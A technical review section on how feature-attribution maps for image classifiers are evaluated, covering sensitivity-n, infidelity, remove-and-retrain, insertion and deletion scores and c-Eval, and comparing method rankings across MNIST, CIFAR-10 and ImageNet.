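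The count is easy to interpret, but it depends on how the network labels a nearly empty image. If the network labels a black square "1", a handwritten 1 might never lose its label during deletion, however good the map is.

### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n uses the scores themselves and tests pixels from the whole map. Ancona and colleagues define a method as satisfying it if, for every set of n pixels, the scores add up to the drop in output when all n are removed together.

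Σ Rᵢ (over the pixels i in S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

When n is the total number of pixels, this property is called completeness. The correct map for the four-pixel network has the property for every n. For example, a and c have scores of 3 and 1, and removing both lowers the output by 4.

For most networks, no attribution map can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Take a network that outputs max(a, b), the larger of two pixels, for an image in which both are 1. Removing either pixel alone doesn't change the output, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0. The conflict arises because each pixel gets one fixed score, while the effect of removing a depends on whether b is still there. Ancona and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP, gradient×input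 and Occlusion-1 satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly.

In practice, researchers measure how close a map comes to meeting the definition. They usually draw 100 random sets of n pixels and calculate the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drops. A correlation of 1 is the best result. This test is less strict than the definition, because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, the map (7, 5, 3, 1) gets a perfect correlation on the four-pixel network even though every score is too high.

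A hundred sets of pixels also sample a large image very sparsely. Gevaert and colleagues therefore divide the image into about 100 segments of similar pixels and remove random groups of segments. The choice of n also needs care, because 100 pixels are 13% of an MNIST digit, 10% of a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.2% of an ImageNet image at the usual size.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of change to the image, not only removal. If I is the amount subtracted from each pixel, then

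infidelity = average of (Σ IᵢRᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The first term is the drop predicted by the map, and the difference in brackets is the actual drop. The formula averages over many random changes I, and a lower result is better. It multiplies each score by the change in its pixel, so it treats scores as rates, like those of the gradient. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing such maps separately from those whose scores already include the pixel's value. This distinction makes no difference in the four-pixel image because every pixel is 1.

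Suppose each change removes one pixel at random. The correct map, (3, 2, 1, 0), has an infidelity of 0. Doubling it to (6, 4, 2, 0) produces errors of 3, 2, 1 and 0, whose squares average 3.5, the same infidelity as a map of all zeros. Gevaert and colleagues avoid penalising a map merely for its scale by multiplying the predicted drops by the constant that makes the error smallest. For the doubled map this constant is ½, which brings the infidelity back to 0.

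| Measure on the four-pixel network | Better | Map (3, 2, 1, 0) | Reverse map (0, 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | 2 | 4 |
| Insertion | Higher | 4 | 2 |
| Minimal subset deletion | Lower | 2 | 4 |
| Minimal subset insertion | Lower | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity-1 (correlation) | Higher | 1 | −1 |
| Infidelity, one pixel removed, no rescaling | Lower | 0 | 5 |

The measures agree here because the network is so simple. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that, in general, infidelity and removal tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

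Infidelity is a family of measures, because the result depends on how the researcher changes the image, and that choice largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues show that the map with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares best fit to the observed drops. The gradient fits best when pixels are changed very slightly, one at a time, while Occlusion-1, with its scores expressed as rates, fits best when pixels are removed one at a time. When the only change is a single jump from the image to the reference image, all maps whose predicted drops add up to the full drop fit equally well.

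For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours look nearly the same. Other researchers add small amounts of noise instead, which is a very different test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes adding noise as a test of robustness and removal as a test of missing features. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, calculates infidelity from 50 samples of noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, while Gevaert and colleagues use 1,000 samples and either remove squares or replace the image with a noisy reference image.

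Iselborn and colleagues found several weaknesses in the noise version, using loan records and photographs of skin lesions. The first was sampling error, which they tested by calculating 640 changes per skin image and repeatedly drawing smaller samples from them. The uncertainty ranges of different attribution methods overlapped heavily. Telling the methods apart took many runs of the network, and a typical evaluation on one of the skin-lesion networks lasted about 95 minutes. Most scores also fell within a very narrow range, so the scores of good and bad maps differed little.

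They also found that nearly blank maps got the worst infidelity scores, worse than maps that were wrong but looked plausible. In the four-pixel network, the map (1, 2, 3, 0) swaps the scores of a and c, yet its infidelity is 2, against 3.5 for the blank map. Iselborn and colleagues argue that misleading maps should score worse than blank ones, because a user can see that a blank map is useless but may believe a misleading one. Whether the ranking is a flaw depends on the purpose, since (1, 2, 3, 0) does predict the drops better than zeros do. The sampling problem seems more serious for comparisons between datasets, though they tested it with noise of only one size, and the results may not carry over to the removal of squares.

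Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change, removes pixels in order of score and accounts for the sign of both the score and the resulting change in the prediction. It uses no random sampling and ran about ten times faster. But they report that it was less accurate on images than on tabular data, so it does not yet solve the problem for photographs.

### The objection to unnatural images

All these measures rely on altered images, which may be unlike anything in the training data. If the network's output drops simply because an image looks strange, the drop is weak evidence that the missing pixels mattered.

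Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

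They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version.
4. Measure their accuracy on the test images with the same share of pixels replaced. The lower it is, the better the map.

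Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first, and removed inputs in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after removing inputs, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

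On photographs from ImageNet and from datasets of birds and food, the best-known methods (the gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) all did worse than a random ranking, although they had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Squaring the scores before ranking them raised all three slightly above random, so part of the failure came from how the test treated negative scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average or compare squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

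ROAR results for CIFAR-10 look similar. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop was used to select which pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM's coarse maps did much better.

### What retraining tests

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it tests the data rather than the original network. For example, if pixels a and b always have the same value and a network uses only a, the correct map for that network is (1, 0). But a network retrained without a can use b instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would rate the correct map as worthless.

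Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that duplicate information can hide a pixel's importance. They argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. That is reasonable, but photographs contain many near-duplicate pixels, so a map that fails ROAR may still correctly identify the pixels the original network relied on.

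The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey 7, which a new network can learn to recognise.

A good ROAR score does not guarantee that a map describes the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across CIFAR-10, SVHN and a dataset of birds. The reason seems to be that blurring groups the removed pixels into larger areas, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels than scattered gaps. On the bird dataset, the retrained network reached 62% accuracy after a random 90% of pixels were removed, but only 5% after a single random rectangle of the same size was removed.

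On CIFAR-10, map smoothness alone accounted for 82–85% of the variation in retrained accuracy. This casts doubt on the poor ROAR scores of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, whose maps tend to be speckled, and on Grad-CAM's good ones.

Without retraining, the score reflects both how important the pixels are and how unusual the altered image is. Retraining, however, produces a different network from the one being explained. Testing the original network therefore seems the better way to judge whether a map describes it, provided there is some way to tell how much of the drop in performance comes from the image being unusual.

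### Floors, ceilings and replacement values

A random map provides a rough baseline. It damages the image in a similar way but contains no information about the network, so a useful method should score better than it. In the four-pixel example, the average deletion score over all possible orders is 3, where the best score is 2 and the worst is 4.

Dummy maps can score surprisingly well on real images. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds: random numbers, an edge detector and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. None of their six measures of agreement ranked all three near the bottom on every network and dataset tested. Deletion ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, perhaps because scattered black dots disrupt a network's output more than a compact hole does. A random map is therefore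 a fairer baseline for speckled maps than for smooth ones, which should also be compared with random blocks.

The accuracy on intact images serves as a ceiling. Insertion scores based on accuracy can then be put on a common scale:

adjusted score = (score − random map's score) / (accuracy on intact images − random map's score)

As an invented example, suppose a method scores 0.60 and a random map scores 0.40 on each of two datasets. If the network classifies 99% of intact images correctly on the first dataset and 70% on the second, the adjusted scores are 0.34 and 0.67. The method therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the random map on the first dataset and two-thirds on the second, even though its raw scores are identical.

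Intact accuracy is only an approximate ceiling. An insertion test starts from an empty image, so even a perfect map scores low at first, and removing pixels that count against a class can raise that class's output above its original level. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the true limits depend on the network. They took two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, and gave each its correct map. The average drop in output was 0.75 for the model with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.90 for the one with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The second model's output fell faster because it relied mostly on one input.

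Backup inputs have a similar effect. The best possible average drop was 0.60 when either of two inputs was enough to keep a part of the output, as in the max(a, b) example, and 0.925 when the network needed both. A network that uses many overlapping clues in a photograph could therefore get a worse deletion score than a digit classifier, even if their attribution maps were equally good.

Edin and colleagues, working with text classifiers, suggest finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce and reporting where the map's score falls between them. Checking every order is impossible for images, and even their faster search, which keeps only the five most promising orders at each step, would need about 3 million runs of the network for a single MNIST digit. Using a random map and the accuracy on intact images as reference points takes far fewer runs.

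The replacement value should also be the same on both datasets, although black blends into an MNIST background but not into a photograph. As Ancona and colleagues note, any replacement value is also a legitimate pixel value, so the network cannot distinguish "missing" from "black". Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random replacement on ImageNet. In deletion tests, the rankings of methods under two replacement values sometimes had a correlation below 0.2. They recommend repeating each test with several values, which would also show whether a difference between datasets depends on the choice of black.

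## Insertion and deletion scores from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Bodria and colleagues published their benchmark as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023, and some of the scores changed between the two. Both versions used the same design, with 100 images per dataset, a blurred starting image for insertion and black pixels for deletion. For ImageNet they used VGG16, a larger network than the one for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

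| Method | Insertion: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Deletion: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (ε rule) | 0.976 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.975 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.128 | 0.118 | 0.019 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.959 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.044 |
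| XRAI | 0.956 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.151 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.297 | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.941 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.081 |
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.388 | 0.221 | 0.051 |

(These are the journal's figures. XRAI merges Integrated Gradients scores into regions. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. LIME cuts the image into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.)

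Integrated Gradients changed the most between the preprint and the journal version. Its CIFAR-10 insertion score rose from 0.50, below LRP and DeepLIFT, to 0.64, the highest of the nine methods. Its CIFAR-10 deletion score fell from 0.148 to 0.118 and is now slightly better than its MNIST score instead of worse. The 0.14 change in insertion is larger than the gap between the first and eighth methods on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of methods by CIFAR-10 insertion is not very reliable. The drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 is much larger than this change and appears in both versions.

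The LRP row covers only the ε rule, which explains why its scores are close to DeepLIFT's. Other rules may do better. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares several versions of LRP on a pixel-flipping test, a form of deletion in which lower scores are better. In one setting, DeepLIFT scored 5.29, the better of two ε versions scored 4.91, and the better of two γ versions scored 4.43.

### The shared fall in insertion

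All nine methods lost between 0.34 and 0.42 from MNIST to CIFAR-10. The methods work in very different ways, so their losses would probably differ more if photographs exposed a weakness in some of them. The similar losses suggest a cause outside the methods.

The accuracy of the networks is part of that cause. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) reports the same insertion and deletion scores for these nine methods, so the networks were presumably the same too. Their weighted F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when the classes are equally common, were 0.99 for MNIST, 0.74 for CIFAR-10 and 0.76 for ImageNet. Accuracy roughly limits how high insertion scores can go, so that limit fell by 0.25 from MNIST to CIFAR-10, equal to about 60% of LRP's loss and 75% of the loss for Integrated Gradients. These shares are rough because the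 F1 scores cover the whole test set and the insertion scores only 100 images.

Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ceiling barely changed, but every insertion score fell again, by amounts ranging from 0.07 for LIME to 0.36 for Grad-CAM. LRP and DeepLIFT lost half their scores, while RISE lost less than a fifth. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more at this step, although it is hard to say why because the network also changed.

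The spread between images also grew. On MNIST, LRP's insertion scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, so nearly every digit scored about the same. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.20, and most other methods showed a similar increase. LRP's average of 0.56 therefore combines very good scores on some photographs with bad scores on others. With 100 images, a standard deviation of 0.20 gives the average a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between LRP's 0.56 and DeepLIFT's 0.57 could easily be sampling error. A fall of 0.4 is far too large to be explained that way.

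Naretto and colleagues also ran a Nemenyi test, which compares the methods' average ranks, and found no method significantly better than the rest. With only three image datasets, the test could detect only very large differences, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

Two additional methods, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, break the common pattern. Both estimate Shapley values, and they had the highest insertion scores of all methods on MNIST, 0.981 and 0.980, but fell to 0.32 and 0.46 on CIFAR-10. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, but compares the image with 100 random training images instead of a black image. The two methods scored almost the same on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Deep-SHAP scored 0.32 and DeepLIFT scored 0.57.

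Naretto and colleagues attribute the fall to the approximation of the Shapley values, which needs more background images as resolution rises. But resolution hardly rises from MNIST to CIFAR-10, so the content of the background images may matter more. MNIST images are mostly black, so a hundred of them, unlike a hundred photographs, make a reference similar to a black square. At least in this case, the method and its settings probably cause some of the fall.

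Their stability measurements don't follow image complexity either. They changed each image slightly and recorded how much the map changed. For LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the maps were six to eight times less stable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but more stable on ImageNet than on MNIST. The small network used for CIFAR-10 may explain why the maps were least stable there.

*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the network matters. It describes a different way of training the classifier. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the new training raised insertion scores by about 84–96% for gradient-based maps and by 12–13% for maps of the Grad-CAM family, with the same images and attribution methods. The insertion score of a method such as Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore depends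 partly on how the classifier was trained.

### What a random map would have added

Neither version of the benchmark includes a random map, and the MNIST scores show why one is needed. LRP's 0.976 is only 0.014 below the network's F1 score. If accuracy had risen linearly from 10% (chance) to 99%, it would have had to do so within the first 3% of pixels, or about 25 of the 784. LRP might be that good, but more likely the network could already classify many of the blurred digits before the test restored any pixels, in which case almost any map would score well.

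LIME's results support this second explanation. Bodria and colleagues observe that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 LIME sometimes treated the whole image as one segment, which gave every pixel the same score, so the pixels could not be ranked. LIME still scored 0.807 on MNIST. It scored 0.41 on CIFAR-10, a drop of 0.40, which is about the same as the drop for LRP, whose maps did not have this problem.

So the score of an uninformative map may have fallen along with all the others. LIME is only a crude substitute for a random map, since its segmentation did work on some images. Without scores for an actual random map, nobody can work out how far each method scored above that baseline on either dataset, which is the comparison needed to show whether the maps themselves got worse.

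Bodria and colleagues judge the methods partly by looking at the maps. They write that LRP, like other pixel-by-pixel methods, works very well on low-resolution images such as MNIST digits but gives unclear maps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When every method highlighted the background in CIFAR-10 pictures of deer, they attributed this to what the network had learned, not to the methods. If a network relies on backgrounds, an accurate map would highlight them and look wrong to a person who expected it to highlight the deer.

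### Deletion scores near the floor

Deletion scores hardly changed between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Four of the nine methods improved and five got worse, in most cases by less than 0.03. The test could have shown only a small difference, so these results are weak evidence that the maps were equally good on both datasets.

Once a deletion test has blackened every pixel, the network makes the same prediction for every image. If the images are spread evenly over ten classes, that prediction is right for one in ten, so accuracy ends at about 0.1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average probability of the correct class also ends there, since the ten probabilities add up to 1. An MNIST image reaches this point early, because it is completely black as soon as the digit's strokes are deleted. The best scores, 0.120 on MNIST and 0.118 on CIFAR-10, are only slightly above 0.1. A curve can dip below 0.1 before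 the end, so this is not a strict minimum, but scores this low mean that accuracy collapsed almost immediately.

The number of classes also explains the apparent improvement on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so accuracy on a black image is about 0.001 instead of 0.1. This is a simpler explanation than Bodria and colleagues' suggestion that performance is easier to destroy when an image contains more information. LRP's score falls from 0.127 on CIFAR-10 to 0.014 on ImageNet, but the ImageNet score is about 14 times the guessing level, compared with 1.3 times on CIFAR-10. Raw deletion scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

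*Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) reports similar LRP scores of 0.314 for insertion and 0.006 for deletion on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. The paper lists the difference as 0.298, but it should be 0.308. The deletion score may be a misprint for 0.016, which would be very close to Bodria and colleagues' 0.014. Either way, LRP again gets a poor insertion score and an excellent deletion score on high-resolution photographs.

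Some researchers respond to such conflicts by trusting insertion more. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the primary measure because small, meaningless changes can fool a network, so deleting pixels may make its output collapse even when nothing important is lost. That is a good reason to discount the low deletion scores on photographs, but it doesn't make the insertion scores reliable, because insertion tests use unnatural images too.

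The replacement values may have favoured some methods too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) works out deletion and insertion scores for six attribution methods on linear models and concludes that the best method depends on the replacement value. In a linear model, removing a pixel changes the output by its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement value. So a method that compares the image with black will rank the pixels perfectly if the test also uses black, but not necessarily if it uses grey or a blur. Naretto and colleagues used a black reference image for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and XRAI, which matches the deletion test but not the insertion test.

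### Comparisons with similar accuracy on both datasets

Guided Backprop is missing from both versions of the benchmark. *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems* (Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs in ten classes. Its deletion tests use a replacement value of zero and run in the usual order and in reverse. With a good map, the output drops quickly in the usual order and slowly in reverse.

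All three methods behaved this way on Fashion-MNIST, but only Integrated Gradients did on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, Guided Backprop was poor again, and the plain gradient did slightly worse than Integrated Gradients. Apicella and colleagues concluded that Integrated Gradients was the most reliable of the three, though some other comparisons support a less harsh judgement of Guided Backprop. Apicella and colleagues published the curves as plots without scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

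Their networks classified 87.3% of Fashion-MNIST images and 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Lower accuracy therefore cannot explain why two of the three methods, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, failed on CIFAR-10, as it partly can in Bodria and colleagues' benchmark. However, the Fashion-MNIST network was small and fully connected, while the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The two methods may have failed because of the deeper network rather than the photographs.

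The plain gradient did better on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10, even though STL-10's photographs have nine times as many pixels and the network classified only 66.3% of them correctly. This result also fits poorly with the idea that attribution simply gets harder as images become more complex.

Apicella and colleagues then used the Integrated Gradients maps to improve the classifiers. They kept only the pixels with positive scores, blanked out the rest and trained the network further on these masked images. Accuracy on masked test images rose to 97.4% for Fashion-MNIST, 90.9% for CIFAR-10 and 97.6% for STL-10. These results are weaker support for the maps than they appear, because each map explained the correct class, which assumes that the class is known in advance. The shape of the mask could therefore reveal the class, much as a greyed-out digit can in ROAR. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge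 that this assumption is unrealistic and present the experiment as a test of what an ideal explanation could contribute.

Another comparison without a large accuracy gap comes from Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*. Their MNIST classifier was 93% accurate and their CIFAR-10 classifier 95%, so for once the network for photographs was the better one. They also avoided showing the classifier images with holes:

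1. An attribution method selects a fixed number of 4×4 blocks of pixels.
2. The test fills the rest of the image with values drawn at random from training images.
3. A second network, trained for the purpose, reconstructs a complete image from this mixture.
4. The original classifier labels the reconstruction.

They then repeated the procedure with the blocks the method had not selected. A good method should give high accuracy from the selected blocks and low accuracy from the others. The results below are for eight blocks, which cover 16% of an MNIST image and 12.5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

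| Method | MNIST: selected blocks | MNIST: other blocks | CIFAR-10: selected blocks | CIFAR-10: other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 24.9% | 89.2% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 24.4% | 89.9% | 32.5% | 49.0% |
| LIME | 68.3% | 88.0% | 31.2% | 50.4% |
| Guided Feature Inversion | 73.8% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 49.7% |
| VIBI | 84.6% | 85.8% | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| Real-X | 85.8% | 85.6% | 39.9% | 49.5% |
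| DoRaR | 86.3% | 84.7% | 39.8% | 48.8% |

(Guided Feature Inversion searches for a mask using the network's internal features. VIBI, Real-X and Qin and colleagues' own DoRaR train an extra network to select the pixels.)

Five of the seven methods lost more than half their accuracy on CIFAR-10. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad improved, because they had done so badly on MNIST. The classifier recognised only a quarter of the digits from the blocks SmoothGrad picked. Yet in Bodria and colleagues' insertion test, SmoothGrad scored 0.959 on MNIST, which seemed to leave almost no room for improvement. Whether a method appears to work on MNIST can thus depend entirely on the test.

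The large losses of the other five methods are weaker evidence about their maps than they appear. When the methods selected only four of the 64 blocks in a CIFAR-10 photograph, the reconstruction network still had the other 94% of the pixels. Yet the classifier got just 49–52% of the reconstructions right, compared with 95% of the original photographs. On MNIST the corresponding figure was 88–91%, close to the classifier's normal accuracy. The reconstruction network evidently worked on digits but not on photographs. It limited accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 50%, and DoRaR's 39.8% looks much better against that limit than against 95%.

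The arrangement of the pixels also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also tested the methods when they selected 64 separate pixels, the same number as in four blocks. With separate pixels, Real-X's score rose from 32.8% to 38.1%, while Guided Feature Inversion's fell from 30.4% to 25.2%.

Qin and colleagues object more generally that insertion and deletion curves assume one ranking can be right for any number of pixels. Given only two pixels of a ship photograph, a network may do better with one pixel of sky and one of water than with two pixels of the hull. Given 64 pixels, it may do better with the ship's outline. The best two pixels may therefore not be among the best 64, in which case no single ranking can score perfectly along the whole curve. This probably affects photographs more than digits, because a digit on a black background has no scenery that could help identify it.

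### Testing without a replacement value

In *c-Eval*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) avoid replacement values altogether. They keep the highest-scored pixels exactly as they are and look for the smallest change to the remaining pixels that makes the network switch to another label. If the fixed pixels really support the prediction, this change should have to be large. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To make images comparable, they divide it by the smallest change that works when every pixel is free to move:

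c-Eval ratio = smallest successful change with the top pixels fixed / smallest successful change with no pixels fixed

Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 3*a* + 4*b* − 6.5, and both pixels have the value 1, so the lead is 0.5. With both pixels free, the smallest change that erases the lead has length 0.5 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.1. With *b* fixed, *a* has to drop by 0.5 / 3 = 0.167, which is 1.67 times that length. With *a* fixed, *b* has to drop by 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, a ratio of 1.25. Fixing *b* makes the prediction harder to overturn than fixing *a* does, so *b* is the better explanation.

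Nobody can calculate the smallest change exactly for real networks, so Vu and colleagues search for it with adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for slight changes that fool a network. In one example, they compared LIME's explanation of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog with a plain block in the centre of the image. The strongest attack needed a change of 0.6297 when LIME's pixels were fixed and 0.6154 when the central block was. LIME did only about 2% better than the block, which ignores the network, though this was a single image.

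The measure can also credit a method for selecting dark pixels. A handwritten 4 has a gap at the top, and filling it with ink would make another digit. Vu and colleagues found that SHAP marked this gap as important, while the other methods missed it. Blackening pixels cannot show that the gap matters, because it is already black. SHAP had exceptionally high c-Eval ratios on all three datasets they used: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, a collection of larger colour photographs.

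DeepLIFT did worse on the two colour datasets than on MNIST. Vu and colleagues suspect that the reference image was the cause. For MNIST they took the settings from DeepLIFT's own code, but they had no procedure for calibrating a reference for colour photographs, so they left it uncalibrated. They also changed the form of the explanations, from the top 10% of individual pixels for most methods on MNIST to whole segments covering about 20% of the image on the colour datasets. Turning DeepLIFT's detailed maps into segments may have made it less accurate.

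The network limited Grad-CAM in a similar way. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a version of VGG whose last convolutional layer had only four positions, so Grad-CAM could distinguish only four regions of the image.

The c-Eval comparison provides little evidence about the other well-known methods. Vu and colleagues tested eight methods on 1,000 MNIST digits, including Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and LRP (which they replaced with gradient×input). They kept only SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT for the tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 700 Caltech101 images.

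## Whether the ranking of methods carries over between datasets

The evidence suggests that the ranking of methods carries over only between fairly similar datasets, and that the choice of measure can change the ranking even on a single dataset. This makes the lower scores on photographs a bigger problem, because the best method in a quick comparison on MNIST may not be the best one for photographs.

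### Sensitivity-n on digits and photographs

Ancona and colleagues measured Sensitivity-n on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for five methods: gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1. For each n, from one pixel to about 80% of the image, they averaged the correlation between summed attributions and output changes over a thousand images from each dataset.

Two kinds of network were trained on MNIST: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a network with two convolutional layers. Each had four versions with different activation functions, and all eight were between 97.9% and 99.1% accurate. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional layers and was 80.5% accurate. The ImageNet network was Inception V3, which is much deeper and was 95.9% accurate on the images used to test it.

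For both digits and photographs, the best method depended on n, the number of pixels in a set. When n is one, Occlusion-1 has a perfect correlation on any dataset, because its score for a pixel is the change in output from removing that pixel. In every experiment, its correlation then fell steadily as n grew. It stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on the simpler networks, but Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the combined effect of many pixels.

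Some of the methods gave similar results, as the links between their formulas would suggest. DeepLIFT's results were close to those of Integrated Gradients on the image networks, and the ε rule matched gradient×input on networks with ReLUs. On a shallow film-review classifier that behaved almost linearly, all five methods reached the maximum correlation for nearly every n.

This is only modest evidence for a stable ranking. Four of the five methods are closely related, so there was little order to preserve, and Ancona and colleagues left out Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM because those methods work only on certain kinds of network. The replacement value also had a different effect on each dataset. With their scaling of pixel values, it was 0, or mid-grey, which leaves visible dots on the black background of a digit but is much less conspicuous in many photographs.

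On Inception V3, the largest network, the gradient-based methods became poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Ancona and colleagues blame this for the speckled look of the heatmaps.

### Fourteen methods against a random map

Gevaert and colleagues cast a much wider net. Their 2022 preprint covers 14 methods:

- the gradient, gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and VarGrad
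- the deconvnet, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM)
- DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP
- Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training images
- LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of LIME that estimates Shapley values

The 2024 journal version adds XRAI and two relatives of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM. Neither version includes LRP. Its ε rule reproduces gradient×input in ReLU networks, so the real gap is the other LRP rules.

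They used eight datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects) and Places-365 (scenes). The model was a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 for the last three datasets, which contain 224×224 photographs. They tested every method on 256 correctly classified images from each dataset and, by default, replaced removed pixels with the dataset mean.

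Each image also got one map of random scores. For every method and measure, they took the difference between the method's score and the random map's score on each image, and tested whether the differences favoured the method. The preprint uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the ranks of the differences. In the journal version, Gevaert and colleagues switched to a paired t-test with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of methods, and reported the size of each effect as

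d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

This test is easy to pass, so a method that fails has done badly. With 256 images, a d of about 0.2 is enough to pass. If the differences are normally distributed, a method with that d beats random scores on only about 58% of images, so a method can pass and still be far from good.

They then rescaled the effects so that the best method on each measure and dataset scored 1. The rescaled results show which methods led on each dataset, but not whether their lead over the random map shrank from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

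| Datasets | Result |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Most methods beat the random map on nearly all measures |
| Fashion-MNIST | Guided Backprop, the deconvnet, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and the Grad-CAM family did significantly worse than the others |
| SVHN | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat the random map on every measure |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Coarse maps led on some measures, fine ones on others |
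| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | The same split between coarse and fine maps, with few differences between datasets |

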